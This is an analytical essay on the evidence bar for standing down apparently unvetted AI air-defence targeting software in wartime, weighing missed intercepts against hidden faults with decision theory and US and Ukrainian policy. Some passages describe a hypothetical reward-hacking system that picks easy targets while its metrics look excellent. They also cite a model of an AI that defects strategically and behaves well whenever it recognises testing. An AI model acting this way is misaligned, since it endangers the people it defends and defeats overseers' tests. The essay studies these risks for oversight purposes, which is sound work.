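# Unequal error costs under attack and the wartime tolerance of unvetted military AI

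## The choice between a missed attack and a doubtful defence system

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) in air defence to help track incoming missiles and drones and decide which weapon should fire at which target. They normally test these systems and have lawyers review them before use. A state under attack has reasons to shorten that process and to keep a system running after someone has raised a doubt about it. People disagree about how much doubt the state should tolerate, largely because an attack that gets through does immediate and visible harm, while the harm from a faulty defence system may stay hidden for months or forever.

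Suppose drones attack a city every night. Missile batteries, gun crews and small interceptor drones defend it, and for some months AI software has assigned their targets. The city put the software into use after a shortened trial because the attacks had already begun. One morning an engineer who maintains the software tells the commander that on several nights it skipped a drone the nearest battery could have hit and assigned that battery one farther away. Other crews shot down the skipped drones, so no one was hurt. When she replays the recorded radar data, the software makes the choice she would have expected. She cannot explain what happened on those nights, and the next attack will probably come that evening after dark.

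The commander can keep the software running or order a stand-down, which means taking it out of use to test and repair it while a fallback, such as older software or human crews, does its work. If the odd behaviour comes from a real fault, keeping the software running risks a false engagement, in which the defence attacks something that was not a threat, such as an airliner or a friendly aircraft. It also risks gaps in the defence that nobody has planned for. If the software was sound, a stand-down results in more missed intercepts, meaning attacking drones, missiles or aircraft that the defence fails to stop.

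As a middle course, the commander might restrict the software, either by keeping it out of the corridor that airliners use or by letting it only propose assignments that an officer must confirm. Confirmation takes seconds, and it helps only if the officer can tell a bad proposal from a good one in the time left. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a US congressional hearing in September 2026 that a person in that position often lacks the information, the time or the ability to challenge the machine. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said, according to Defense News' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). A restricted system can therefore miss drones because of the delay and still act on a faulty proposal.

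The evidence bar is the strength of evidence at which the commander ought to order a stand-down, and the dispute is about where to set it.

### From detection to interception

The city is invented, but software of this kind is already running in real ones. By the autumn of 2026, the Ukrainian developers of Ai-Petri, an electronic warfare system that disrupts drones' navigation, had a program that divides targets among different defences. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *Developers of Ai-Petri electronic warfare system move away from hardware*, it was operating in experimental mode in Kyiv, Odesa and Zaporizhzhia, and the developers were launching it in Dnipro.

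In rough outline, such a program merges reports from radars, cameras and other sensors into one picture, with a track for each object in the air. It estimates what each object is and where it is heading, then assigns weapons to targets within the limits of each weapon's range and ammunition. If some of the defences are jammers, it also has to choose radio frequencies that do not jam the city's own interceptors. When a drone falls or a new one appears, the software reassigns the free weapons. It repeats these steps until the attack ends.

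Human crews can do the same job, only more slowly. A Ukrainian special forces soldier with the call sign "Skif", who helped to develop Ai-Petri, described the difficulty in Obozrevatel's *Стратегическое решение* ("A strategic decision"). During a mass attack, a command post has to follow hundreds of targets at once. Several crews may fire at one drone while nobody covers another. Operators begin to tire and lose concentration after 15 to 20 minutes, and an attack can last for hours. Skif has an interest in promoting the product, and the article gives no trial results to check his account against. Still, his account shows how a defence that fell back on human crews might miss drones during a mass attack.

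Interceptors are also being automated. Ukraine's defence ministry announced in June 2026 that a domestic firm had automated 95% of an interception, from the launch of the interceptor drone to the destruction of the attacker, according to *Українські дрони вже автономно знищують «шахеди»* in the computing outlet Компьютерное Обозрение. If the ministry's figure is even roughly right, people now do only a small part of an interception and have few chances to notice an error.

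### What shows and what stays hidden

When a drone gets through, people in the city know within minutes. Officials can soon say when and where it exploded and how many people it killed, and residents will ask them to explain the loss.

A fault in the assignment software leaves much less evidence. In the engineer's case it left only a puzzling line in a log, because other crews happened to cover the gap. Joseph Chapa, a former military officer and scholar of military ethics, told the same congressional hearing that statistical AI can produce very different outputs after small changes in its inputs, and that with more complex systems it can be hard to reconstruct afterwards how a particular recommendation came about. He was talking about military AI in general, at a hearing mostly about targeting, but both points apply to the engineer's problem and suggest why such a fault may never come to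 light. If her recording differed even slightly from what the sensors delivered on the night, the behaviour could vanish.

Some faults come to light at once. If the software sent a missile into an airliner, the public would know within a day. A fault stays hidden when it has not yet done any damage and, less obviously, when it lets the enemy do the damage. If the software misses a drone and no other crew is there to cover, people will see the missed intercept, but they will blame the size of the attack and ask for more air defence. Nobody has much reason to look for the cause in the software.

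### Unreliable or misaligned

The engineer's report has several possible explanations, and in one of them the software was doing its job better than she realised. It may have left the near drone to a gun crew, who could shoot it down cheaply, and saved the missile for a drone that only a missile could reach.

The software may instead be unreliable, meaning that it fails more often, or in other conditions, than its users expect. In heavy rain, for example, it might merge the radar tracks of two drones flying close together, count them as one, and send only one interceptor, so the other drone may get through. The engineer's replay looks normal because her recording has passed through a filter that removes the radar clutter caused by rain.

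A misaligned AI system poses a different problem, because it competently pursues something other than what its operators intend. Suppose that developers trained the software in simulation and rewarded it for every drone shot down, and it learnt to send each interceptor after the drone it was most certain to hit, wherever that drone was going. The operators want to protect people and power stations, but the system would pass over a difficult drone on its way to a hospital for an easy one above empty fields. Its nightly interception rate would still look excellent. This example illustrates how training might go wrong and does not describe a known incident.

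The distinction affects what the commander does next. More testing in the right conditions, in this case rain, will tend to expose an unreliable system. It may not expose a misaligned one if the testers measure the same thing the software has learnt to pursue. An engineer who checked the interception rate, for example, would find that it had gone up.

How much her report should change the commander's mind depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable such a warning sign is if the system is dangerous than if it is sound. Complex software that works well may often do things its engineers cannot explain, in which case one more unexplained choice is weak evidence of danger. The evidence is strong if sound software almost never does this.

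### Approving a new system and keeping an old one

If the engineer had raised her doubt before the city adopted the software, an official could have rejected it without weakening the city's existing defence. Once the system is running, a commander who shuts it down makes that night's defence worse, and the crews who must take over may not have assigned targets by hand for months.

Once a system is running, the burden of proof also tends to shift from its sponsors, who had to show that it was good enough, to anyone who thinks it is not. This is partly reasonable, because a running system has a record of real use, while a new one has only test results. But that record includes only the faults that someone noticed, and if the argument above is right, most faults may go unnoticed.

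The terms "unvetted" and "doubtful" help to keep the decisions apart. An unvetted system is one in use whose vetting was skipped, shortened or left unfinished. A doubtful system is one in use for which there is some evidence, but no proof, of unreliability or misalignment. A system can be one without being the other. A thoroughly tested system may start to behave strangely in its third year, and a hastily adopted one may never give cause for doubt. The city's software is both, and the engineer's report is hard to set aside because nobody ran the tests that might have explained the behaviour.

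Repairs blur the line again, because a patched system is partly new. Under a US rule in effect since 8 September 2026, a human must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. An engineer who used an AI coding tool for an urgent fix to such a function would still need a colleague to review it.

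### The ordinary course of vetting

Vetting covers the testing, safety review and legal review a system passes before use, and the checks its owners repeat during use. In developmental testing, which comes first, engineers check in simulation and on test ranges whether the system meets its specification. In operational testing, ordinary crews then use it in conditions as close to combat as the testers can manage, ideally against an opponent who jams and sends decoys. A safety review identifies how the system could hurt its own side or bystanders, and how to prevent that. In a legal review, lawyers examine whether the weapon and its intended use comply with the law, especially the law of war. A counter-drone system in the United States also needs permission to connect to military networks and to use radio frequencies, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS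 Employment*.

The main American rulebook for autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It binds only US forces, but it is detailed enough to serve as a baseline. It counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, the weapon can pick its targets and attack them without further operator input. The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a "human in the loop", a phrase that never appears in the department's policy, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis of the 2012 version by the think tank CSIS.

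Developers must therefore test the weapon realistically, against an adversary who adapts, and look for behaviour nobody anticipated. The weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or request operator input. Operators need clear information on its status and a clear way to switch functions off. Three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development begins. Three officials, two of them the same, must approve it again before it enters operational use. Lawyers report at both stages. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior officials' review if there is an urgent military need.

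Under the American directive, the city's software would not need the senior review if it only ranked targets and an officer picked among them, because the directive classes such software as semi-autonomous and exempts it. If the software picked targets itself under an operator's supervision, it might still be exempt. The directive exempts supervised systems that defend "installations with personnel" against sudden or massed attack, provided that they fire at objects and not at people, but it does not settle whether a whole city counts as an installation. The testing duties apply in every case, as does the directive's definition of fielding, which is based on operational use and expressly includes prototypes. An "experimental mode" over a city under real attack would therefore probably count as fielding.

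The directive's rules for fielded systems matter most to the engineer's problem. The weapon's owners must watch for changes in the system or its surroundings that call for new tests, and must retest the software when they alter it. Before fielding, they must show that they can reprogram the system quickly if it misbehaves. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, also require the ability to deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. The directive does not specify how much evidence of such behaviour obliges a commander to deactivate the system. It requires "sufficient confidence" and has a senior official oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. It also states that reducing failures to an acceptable level does not mean seeking "the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets", so the baseline already weighs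 the risk of failure against the risk of not engaging.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how demanding the process is in practice. CSIS called the senior review "incredibly rigorous". Yet in 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted. In 2023 the department would not discuss the review of any particular weapon with reporters, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Monitoring also looks patchy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible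 AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). An army that does not monitor a system will receive few reports like the engineer's. However, ten is a small sample, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a hurried rewrite that weakened the reviews would risk friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that adversaries might provoke such incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems. Both chambers of Congress were drafting their own provisions that summer, and the Senate's were more specific than the House's, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The 90 days ran out in early September,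 but no new text appears to have become public by early December.

### Three positions on the evidence bar

Some hold that delay is the greater danger, so a state under attack should keep a doubtful system running until the evidence against it is strong. A Pentagon memorandum of 28 September 2026 leans this way. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, it tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use. Others hold that untested systems are the greater danger. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency names the lack of a proper framework for judging AI models before they reach the field as the greatest risk. A third camp would keep the ordinary rules, with a narrow exception for what the political philosopher Michael Walzer calls a supreme emergency, an imminent threat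 of defeat so terrible that a state may override some rules of war.

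## How unequal losses change the evidence needed

The three camps could accept every fact in the engineer's report and still disagree about what the commander should do, because they fear different mistakes. Statistical decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, measures those mistakes on one scale. For each choice, the decision maker multiplies every possible loss by its probability and adds the results to get the expected loss. The better choice is the one with the smaller expected loss.

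### The rule

Let *p* be the probability that the system is dangerous, whether unreliable or misaligned, and *H* the number of people who will die if a dangerous system keeps running. Keeping the system on then costs *p* × *H* lives on average. A stand-down costs *C*, the extra deaths from missed intercepts while the fallback does the work, and the city pays that price whether or not the system turns out to be dangerous. Testing may also fail to find the danger. If *d* is the share of dangers that a test catches, the expected loss from a stand-down is *C* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *H*. This is smaller than *p* × *H* when

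*p* × *d* × *H* > *C*

The commander should therefore order a stand-down once *p* rises above *C* / (*d* × *H*).

Doctors who must decide whether to treat a patient without a firm diagnosis face a similar choice. In 1975 the physicians Pauker and Kassirer asked at what probability of disease treating and not treating have the same expected value. *The threshold model revisited* sets out the calculation. Above that probability, the doctor should treat. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes the threshold as the link between evidence, which comes in degrees, and the yes-or-no decision to act. The commander's evidence bar links evidence to action in the same way.

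Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, applies the rule to panic. If fleeing from a noise uses 100 calories and a lion attack is equivalent to losing 10,000, fleeing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. At that threshold, 99 of every 100 flights are false alarms, and each is still the right decision. Nesse's formula has no *d* because he assumes that flight gives complete protection. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* similarly advises people who can easily tolerate false alarms to set a very low threshold for alerts. But Nesse had in mind responses with minor consequences, and the consequences of a stand-down under nightly attack are not minor.

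The commander also should not wait until a fault is more likely than not. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) explains that choosing the likelier possibility is the best policy only if both errors do equal harm. It adds that the probabilities must be calibrated, so that about one in a hundred of the systems given a 1% chance of being dangerous are in fact dangerous. This condition is hard to meet in war, and an army with only a handful of new AI systems has no way to check it.

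### An invented example

Suppose 100 drones attack the city every day. The defence stops 90 of them with the software running and 75 with the fallback, so a stand-down lets 15 more through each day. Each missed drone kills 0.5 people on average. If testing takes 14 days, *C* is 15 × 0.5 × 14, or 105 lives. Suppose also that a dangerous system would kill 10,000 people before anyone found the cause, and that the test catches every danger. Then *H* is 10,000, *d* is 1, and the threshold is 105 / 10,000, or 1.05%.

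Before the engineer reported a warning sign, the commander put the chance of danger at 0.5%, or odds of 1 to 199. (The chance for real systems is disputed.) The threshold of 1.05% is odds of about 1 to 94. By Bayes' theorem, a warning sign multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, so the engineer's report justifies a stand-down if its likelihood ratio is at least 199 / 94, or about 2.1.

Signal detection theory gives the same number. It describes how observers sort ambiguous signals, such as a blurred shape on a mammogram, into two classes. The observer picks a criterion, the signal level above which to act. Lowering it reduces missed detections but increases false alarms. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) gives a formula for the expected value of any criterion, using the base rate of danger and the payoffs of the four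 possible outcomes. The best criterion is where the likelihood ratio equals the odds against danger, times the cost of a false alarm, divided by the net gain from a correct alarm. For the city, that is 199 × 105 / 9,895, or about 2.1.

A ratio of 2.1 is modest. If 10% of sound systems would at some point make choices that their engineers cannot explain, the report is strong enough if at least 21% of dangerous systems would too.

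If the city acts at this threshold, most stand-downs will find nothing. On average it would have to order about 95 of them, losing 105 lives each time, to find one dangerous system and save 10,000 people. No commander will order enough stand-downs for the losses to balance, and one who orders a single stand-down will very probably have to explain 105 deaths after a test that found nothing wrong.

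The example's invented rates of 90% and 75% are close to those of a real defence. Ukraine's General Staff said that Russia launched about 273 drones a day in the week of 22 to 28 November 2026, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. Ukrainian forces stopped 91% of the slower drones and 77.4% of the jet-powered ones, although this gap is between types of drone and not between software and fallback.

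The invented death toll looks too high. In October 2026 Ukraine failed to stop 1,614 of 6,473 attack drones, according to General Staff figures in UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026). UN monitors counted 177 civilians killed by long-range missiles and drones that month, according to a Bulgarian report, *Кървав октомври 2026 г. 95% повече убити цивилни в Украйна* (2026). That is about 0.11 deaths for each missed drone, even counting people killed by missiles. At that rate a stand-down would lead to 23 deaths in the city, and the threshold would be 0.23%, below the 0.5% the commander assumed before any warning.

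Single nights can be much worse than the average. In one attack in June, 33 missiles and 33 drones got through and killed at least 22 civilians, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Civilian casualty figures in 2026 are approximately 20% higher* (2026). That is 0.33 deaths per hit, which would put the threshold at 0.7%. Counts of civilians killed by weapons leave out both soldiers and people who die later because a drone hit a power station.

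### Real losses and discounted harm

Before the war, the same city has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being attacked on any given day. A 14-day stand-down then leads to 0.105 deaths on average, and the threshold falls to 0.00105%. The commander's 0.5% is nearly 500 times higher, so the city should test the software without waiting for a warning sign. *A binary prototype for time-series surveillance and intervention*, a model from public health, has the same pattern. The authorities should always act if action costs little enough and never act if it costs too much. Watching for signs is worthwhile only between these extremes, and only if the watching itself costs little.

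The peacetime figure assumes that *H* stays at 10,000. That seems fair for a fault that could shoot down an airliner, since this can happen without a war. A fault that leaves a gap in the defence kills people only during an attack, but the city bought the software for a war that might come, and the fault would still be there when it did.

Between peace and war, the threshold for standing the system down rises a thousandfold, from 0.00105% to 1.05%. The state therefore requires stronger evidence of danger before it stands the system down, which means it accepts weaker proof that the system is safe. It has good reason to, because more people would die during a stand-down in war than in peace.

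Suppose instead that the city is already under attack and the commander counts the unseen harm as 1,000 deaths, a tenth of its actual size. The threshold becomes 10.5%, and a warning sign now needs a likelihood ratio of about 23, although the drones and the software are the same. If one sound system in ten shows unexplained behaviour, a report of such behaviour can never have a likelihood ratio above 10, so it could not lead to a stand-down however accurate it was. At a 5% chance of danger, the commander would accept an expected loss of 500 lives to save 105.

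This higher bar is unjustified if *H* is really 10,000. Whether people in wartime discount unseen harm is a question for psychology, but they are likely to set the bar wrongly even if they don't. Lynn and colleagues note that people in experiments do not easily adapt their criterion to the payoffs.

A smaller *H* is justified if the war may end before the fault does its damage, or if a routine update may happen to remove the fault, because either would reduce the expected number of deaths. Doubt about whether the system is dangerous at all does not justify a smaller *H*, because *p* already accounts for that doubt and reducing *H* as well would count it twice. The possibility that the victims might be foreign airline passengers, or that nobody would trace their deaths to the software, does not justify a smaller *H* either.

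The two cases can look the same to a reviewer. A commander who insists on a likelihood ratio of 23 would be right if *H* really were 1,000, or if each missed drone killed five people. The reviewer could tell the cases apart only if the commander had written down *C* and *H* separately and given reasons for each value.

### What two weeks of testing can find

The example assumed that the test catches every danger, which is unlikely when faults are rare. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026), who works at a security company's research lab, calculates how often a test of a given size misses a failure of a given frequency. The paper is about safety tests for AI models, but the formula applies to any series of independent trials. A failure that occurs on average once in 1,000 trials has a 59% chance of not appearing in 520.

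In a 14-day trial, the city's attackers send 1,400 drones, which the software assigns while the fallback controls the weapons. A fault that affects one assignment in 1,000 has a 75% chance of appearing at least once, and the threshold rises to 1.4%. For a fault that affects one in 10,000, the chance is only 13% and the threshold is 8%. Engineers can run far more assignments in simulation, but success there is evidence about real use only if the simulated inputs resemble the real ones. The engineer's replay would not have met that condition if a filter had removed the rain from her recording.

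A misaligned system is harder to catch if it can recognise a test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) models an AI that chooses how often to defect, or act against its operators' wishes, to maximise its expected payoff. A single defection in testing prevents its deployment. In the simplest version, the AI gains nothing from compliance and cannot tell testing from real use. If it faces *n* test cases, its best policy is to defect in about one case in *n* + 1. For large *n*, the test catches it about 63% of the time, which would put the city's threshold at 1.7%.

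If the AI can tell when it is being tested, it can behave well in every test. With *d* at 5%, the threshold is 21%. With *d* at zero, no level of suspicion would justify a stand-down for that test, because 105 people would die and the engineers would learn nothing.

When suspicion is high, even a decent test may be pointless. Pauker and Kassirer later divided their single threshold into two, as *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains. The doctor does nothing below the lower threshold, tests first between the two, and treats without a test above the upper one.

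For the city, suppose the test catches half of all dangers and engineers cannot repair what they find. The alternative to the software is then a year of the fallback, which causes 7.5 extra deaths a day, or about 2,740 in all. A dangerous system would cause 10,000 deaths over the same year. Below a 3% chance of danger, the commander should leave the software on. Between 3% and 43%, a stand-down with a test is best. Above 43%, even a clean result would leave too much doubt to turn the software back on that year, so there is no point in waiting for the result. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* makes the same point about medicine, where a test is useful only if it can change what the doctor does.

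### Testing one battery in ten

The city could switch off the software in one battery at a time. Suppose it has ten batteries, each covering a tenth of the attack. Without the software, one battery misses 2.5 drones a day instead of 1. Over 14 days the city loses 10.5 more lives, compared with 105 more if it switches off the software in all ten. The threshold drops to 0.105%, well below the commander's 0.5%. On these numbers, the city should test one battery even if the engineer has noticed nothing.

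This works if all ten batteries share the fault, as they would if it were in their common software, because what the engineers learn from one then protects the other nine. If the fault were in only one battery, such as a badly installed sensor, and equally likely to be in any of the ten, testing one would catch it a tenth of the time and the threshold would return to 1.05%. The harm also has to come after the two weeks of testing. If it all came during them, the other nine batteries would still do nine-tenths of the damage, and the threshold would again be 1.05%.

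A single battery also sees fewer drones. In 14 days it has 140 assignments to learn from, so a one-in-1,000 fault has only a 13% chance of appearing. The threshold is then 0.8%, and the commander needs a warning sign after all. The engineers can avoid much of this loss of data if they feed the battery's computer the radar picture of the whole city.

The enemy may notice the weak sector and send more drones through it. If the chance of danger is 0.5%, the test is worth losing up to 50 lives. It would lose that many if about 48% of all the drones went through the weak sector, so the test is still justified if the enemy reroutes a good number of drones, but not if it concentrates its attack there.

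Resting one battery also does less harm when a city has ten. *Stealthy Sensor Attacks on IoT-Enabled Model Predictive Control of Perishable-Goods Production* simulated a factory whose safeguards switch off any sensor that looks compromised. Mistaken shutdowns raised production costs by 1 to 4% in one set-up and by 5 to 13% in another, where each remaining sensor mattered more. A factory is a loose parallel, but a city with three batteries can expect to lose more than a third of its protection by resting one.

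A similar calculation applies to restricting the software. If an officer has to confirm every assignment, and the delay lets two more drones through each day, the city loses one more life a day. After 105 days, the restriction has led to as many deaths as a full stand-down. It may have prevented some harm, but nobody has learned from it whether the software is sound.

### When the estimates are wrong

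The example contains several quieter assumptions. The table changes them one at a time, starting from the full stand-down with a threshold of 1.05%.

| Assumption in the example | Change | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Testing takes 14 days | It takes 28 days | 2.10% |
| The enemy keeps sending 100 drones a day | It sends 200 during the stand-down | 2.10% |
| A weaker defence causes no wider disaster | It adds a 1% chance of 10,000 further deaths | 2.05% |
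| The test never condemns sound software | It condemns one sound system in 20, which stays off for 30 more days | 1.16% |
| Engineers repair a dangerous system at once | The repair takes 30 days | 1.07% |
| Engineers can repair a dangerous system | They cannot, and the fallback serves for a year | 1.45% |

None of these changes more than doubles the threshold, but uncertainty about *H* can change it much more. If *H* could be anywhere from 1,000 to 100,000, the threshold could be anywhere from 10.5% to 0.105%.

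The rule uses the average over that range, not the middle value of 10,000 that a commander might settle on. If 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 are equally likely, the average is 37,000 and the threshold is 0.28%, so the city should test without a warning. Lynn and colleagues found a similar effect in an example about cycling to work in uncertain weather. The best criterion for the average cost of getting wet differed from the average of the best criteria for light and heavy rain.

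The largest guess dominates an average. Here 100,000 accounts for 90% of the total, and it may be the figure with the least evidence behind it. Anyone who can think of a bigger catastrophe can then force a stand-down. It may be easier to work backwards. At a 0.5% chance of danger, a full stand-down is justified if *H* is above 21,000, and a warning sign with a likelihood ratio of 10 lowers that threshold to about 2,200. The commander then only has to judge whether *H* is above or below the threshold.

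The warning sign may also change *H*. *The threshold model revisited* treats separately the case in which probabilities and outcomes depend on each other, and the engineer's report could be an example. Suppose the report raises the chance of danger to 5%, but the faults that would explain it are mostly mild, such as merging two radar tracks in heavy rain. If that lowers *H* to 1,500, the expected harm is 75 lives, and the commander should leave the software on despite strong evidence that something is wrong.

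*H* depends on how long the system would otherwise run. Suppose the 10,000 deaths would be spread evenly over 1,000 days, and the army already plans an overhaul on day 100 that would find the fault. A stand-down today can prevent only 1,000 deaths, and the threshold is 10.5%. If daily deaths instead grow steadily from zero, perhaps because officers hand the software more decisions each month, only 100 of the 10,000 deaths fall in the first 100 days. The commander should wait for the overhaul in that case, because a stand-down would cause more deaths than it could prevent even if the system were certainly dangerous.

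Without a planned overhaul, growing exposure has the opposite effect. If the war and the fault last 2,000 days instead of 1,000, harm at a constant rate doubles to 20,000 deaths, while harm that keeps growing reaches 40,000 and lowers the threshold to 0.26%. A promise to test later therefore greatly affects what the commander should do now, and the commander should weight it by the chance that the army will keep it.

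The human crews who serve as the fallback can also lose skill. After a year of the software doing their work, they might stop only 60 drones a day. A stand-down would then cause 210 deaths, the threshold would be 2.1%, and the likelihood ratio required of a warning sign would be about 4.3. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) gives a related example of an alarm meant to stop a failing AI agent and start it afresh. The same alarm lowers the success rate by five percentage points if fresh starts never succeed, and raises it by 35 points if they succeed 80% of the time.

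On the night itself, the commander is right to require more evidence when the crews are weak, since the extra deaths would be real. But the army would be responsible for some of those deaths because it let the crews lose their skill, and the longer it relies on the software, the more evidence it will need to justify checking the software. If practice kept the crews good enough to stop 85 drones a day, a stand-down would lead to 35 additional deaths, and at a 0.5% chance of danger the commander could order one without any warning sign.

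## The case that delay is the greater danger

In an AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026; the administration's name for the Department of Defense). He had decided for his whole department how to weigh the risks that the invented commander had to compare for one city.

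Hegseth expects military AI to be a race for the foreseeable future and thinks the side that learns faster will win. Commercial models improve so quickly that a force which takes a year to approve one will fight with an outdated version. He also thinks armies learn mainly from use. Operators try a system in the field and report within days what went wrong, and developers send back a better version before the enemy has adapted. A long review before first use postpones that learning.

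The memo sets deadlines based on this view. New models should reach the forces within 30 days of their public release, and Hegseth made that pace a primary criterion for buying them. He told officials to judge risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and may waive any requirement not set by statute. He also ordered the removal of "blockers" in a list that includes testing and certification. This could mean obstacles to testing or testing itself, but the list ends with "other policies that inhibit" rapid fielding, which suggests the latter. Officials must report monthly on how fast the main projects deploy, but the public text does not require a similar count of failures.

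Hegseth does not define "imperfect alignment". AI researchers would read it as mild misalignment, which would mean he is prepared to field some misaligned systems. Managers also use "alignment" for agreement between offices, and he may have meant only that nobody should wait until every office agrees. The difference matters because his case rests on learning from use. Users can report faults they see, but they will not report a misaligned system that scores well on the measure they check.

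The memo's scope makes the sentence even harder to judge. It covers chatbots for three million military and civilian staff, and few people would object to a hasty release of software that drafts letters. But the memo also covers AI agents for battle management, up to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

### Who has to give reasons

In a memo of 28 September, Hegseth applied the same thinking to weapons and sensors that protect American bases and other sites against drones. Not all of these systems use AI, but the memo shows how a government can move the burden of proof onto officials who reject a request to use one. They must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone body, ExecutiveGov reported. Each approval step needs a named owner and a deadline. If an official does not respond within 30 days, the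 requester must notify Hegseth's office.

A corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, issued on 5 November, tells officials to record every delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The correction changed the route for finished legal reviews, which now go to the department's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser instead of a deputy general counsel.

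There is a good argument for making officials sign their refusals. If an approved jammer disrupts an airliner's navigation, investigators will find the signature of the official who approved it, but if a drone hits a base while a request sits in a queue, they may find no one person who chose to wait. An official who wants a quiet career therefore has a reason to be slow. The task force's spokesman, Adam Scher, described the remedy as "treating administrative delay as risk" (quoted in Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

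The remedy corrects a bias toward refusal but may create one toward approval. The department's press release, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted, describes no similar record for approvals that turn out badly. An official who doubts a system must now write a justification and expect a call from a superior, while one who approves it doesn't have to write anything comparable. Still, a written refusal could also help the cautious side. If it describes a real fault, the task force can warn every other unit that has asked for the same system.

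Much of the September memo saves time without lowering the standard of evidence. It bars the services from repeating a safety review of the same system in the same configuration and use, unless a material change creates a new risk. One service can rely on another's test results. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. A second safety review may catch what the first one missed, but repeating the review is an inefficient way to find faults.

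The provision on interim approvals goes further. When testing indicates low or manageable risk, officials are to issue an interim, conditional or time-limited approval and complete the long-term paperwork while operators use the system. A time limit can protect against error, because the sponsor has to justify the system again when the approval expires. But by then crews may depend on the system, and a commander who lets the approval lapse will face the consequences of a stand-down. The release gives no maximum length for an interim approval.

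The memo does leave the rules on operational use unchanged, and it does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise the safety of the public or service members. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Hegseth also promised the department would not take unjustified risks with new technology. Supporters and critics could both accept that promise and still disagree about which risks are justified.

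### The president's memorandum

President Trump's NSPM-11 of June 2026 also calls for faster adoption, but the White House text requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Controllable means that people can monitor what a system does and take corrective action. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Horowitz, Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, reads the memorandum as requiring both speed and safeguards, with neither traded for the other. Hegseth's January sentence, by contrast, trades safeguards for speed.

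The timetable favours Hegseth's version. In January he ordered the 30-day pace for new models. The deadline for submitting standard methods for testing AI, and for revising procurement so that the newest models could come in quickly, was 3 October. So for most of the year the department was under orders to hurry without having agreed on how to test.

NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. If the city's engineer worked for the vendor, she could warn the commander but could not shut the software down herself. The rule is sensible as far as it goes, because the vendor does not know how many drones will come tonight and does not answer to the families of people who die if the defence fails.

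But a vendor may be the first to learn of a fault, perhaps from another customer. It would then have to persuade the government before it could withdraw the system, and the public text does not require it to report what it knows. Nguyen traces the rule to a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which refused to drop contract limits barring the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Because that dispute was over what the military may do with a working system, a rule written to win it may fit badly when the system is faulty.

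Michael Horowitz, the commentary's other author, used to direct the Pentagon office that receives requests for review under Directive 3000.09. He finds more continuity with the Biden administration's policy than the White House admits, and he approves of holding commanders responsible for how they use AI. But he doubts that people trust this White House to carry out such a policy.

### Waivers for urgent need

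In 2023, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 already let the Deputy Secretary waive the senior review of a weapon in cases of urgent need. Any of the four senior officials who would take part in the review may request the waiver. The weapon must still be tested and monitored, but the senior officials no longer verify that the testing was adequate or that the monitoring exists. The directive does not define urgent need, set an end date for a waiver, or require the review to take place later.

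The Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute. Because the directive is department policy, the board might also be able to waive parts of the directive's testing section, though Hegseth's memo leaves this unclear.

The overdue revision that Trump ordered could do so. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which merges sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. The directive applies only to weapon systems, so this definition would rule out any argument that the city's software is only an aid to the batteries.

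### Ukraine under attack

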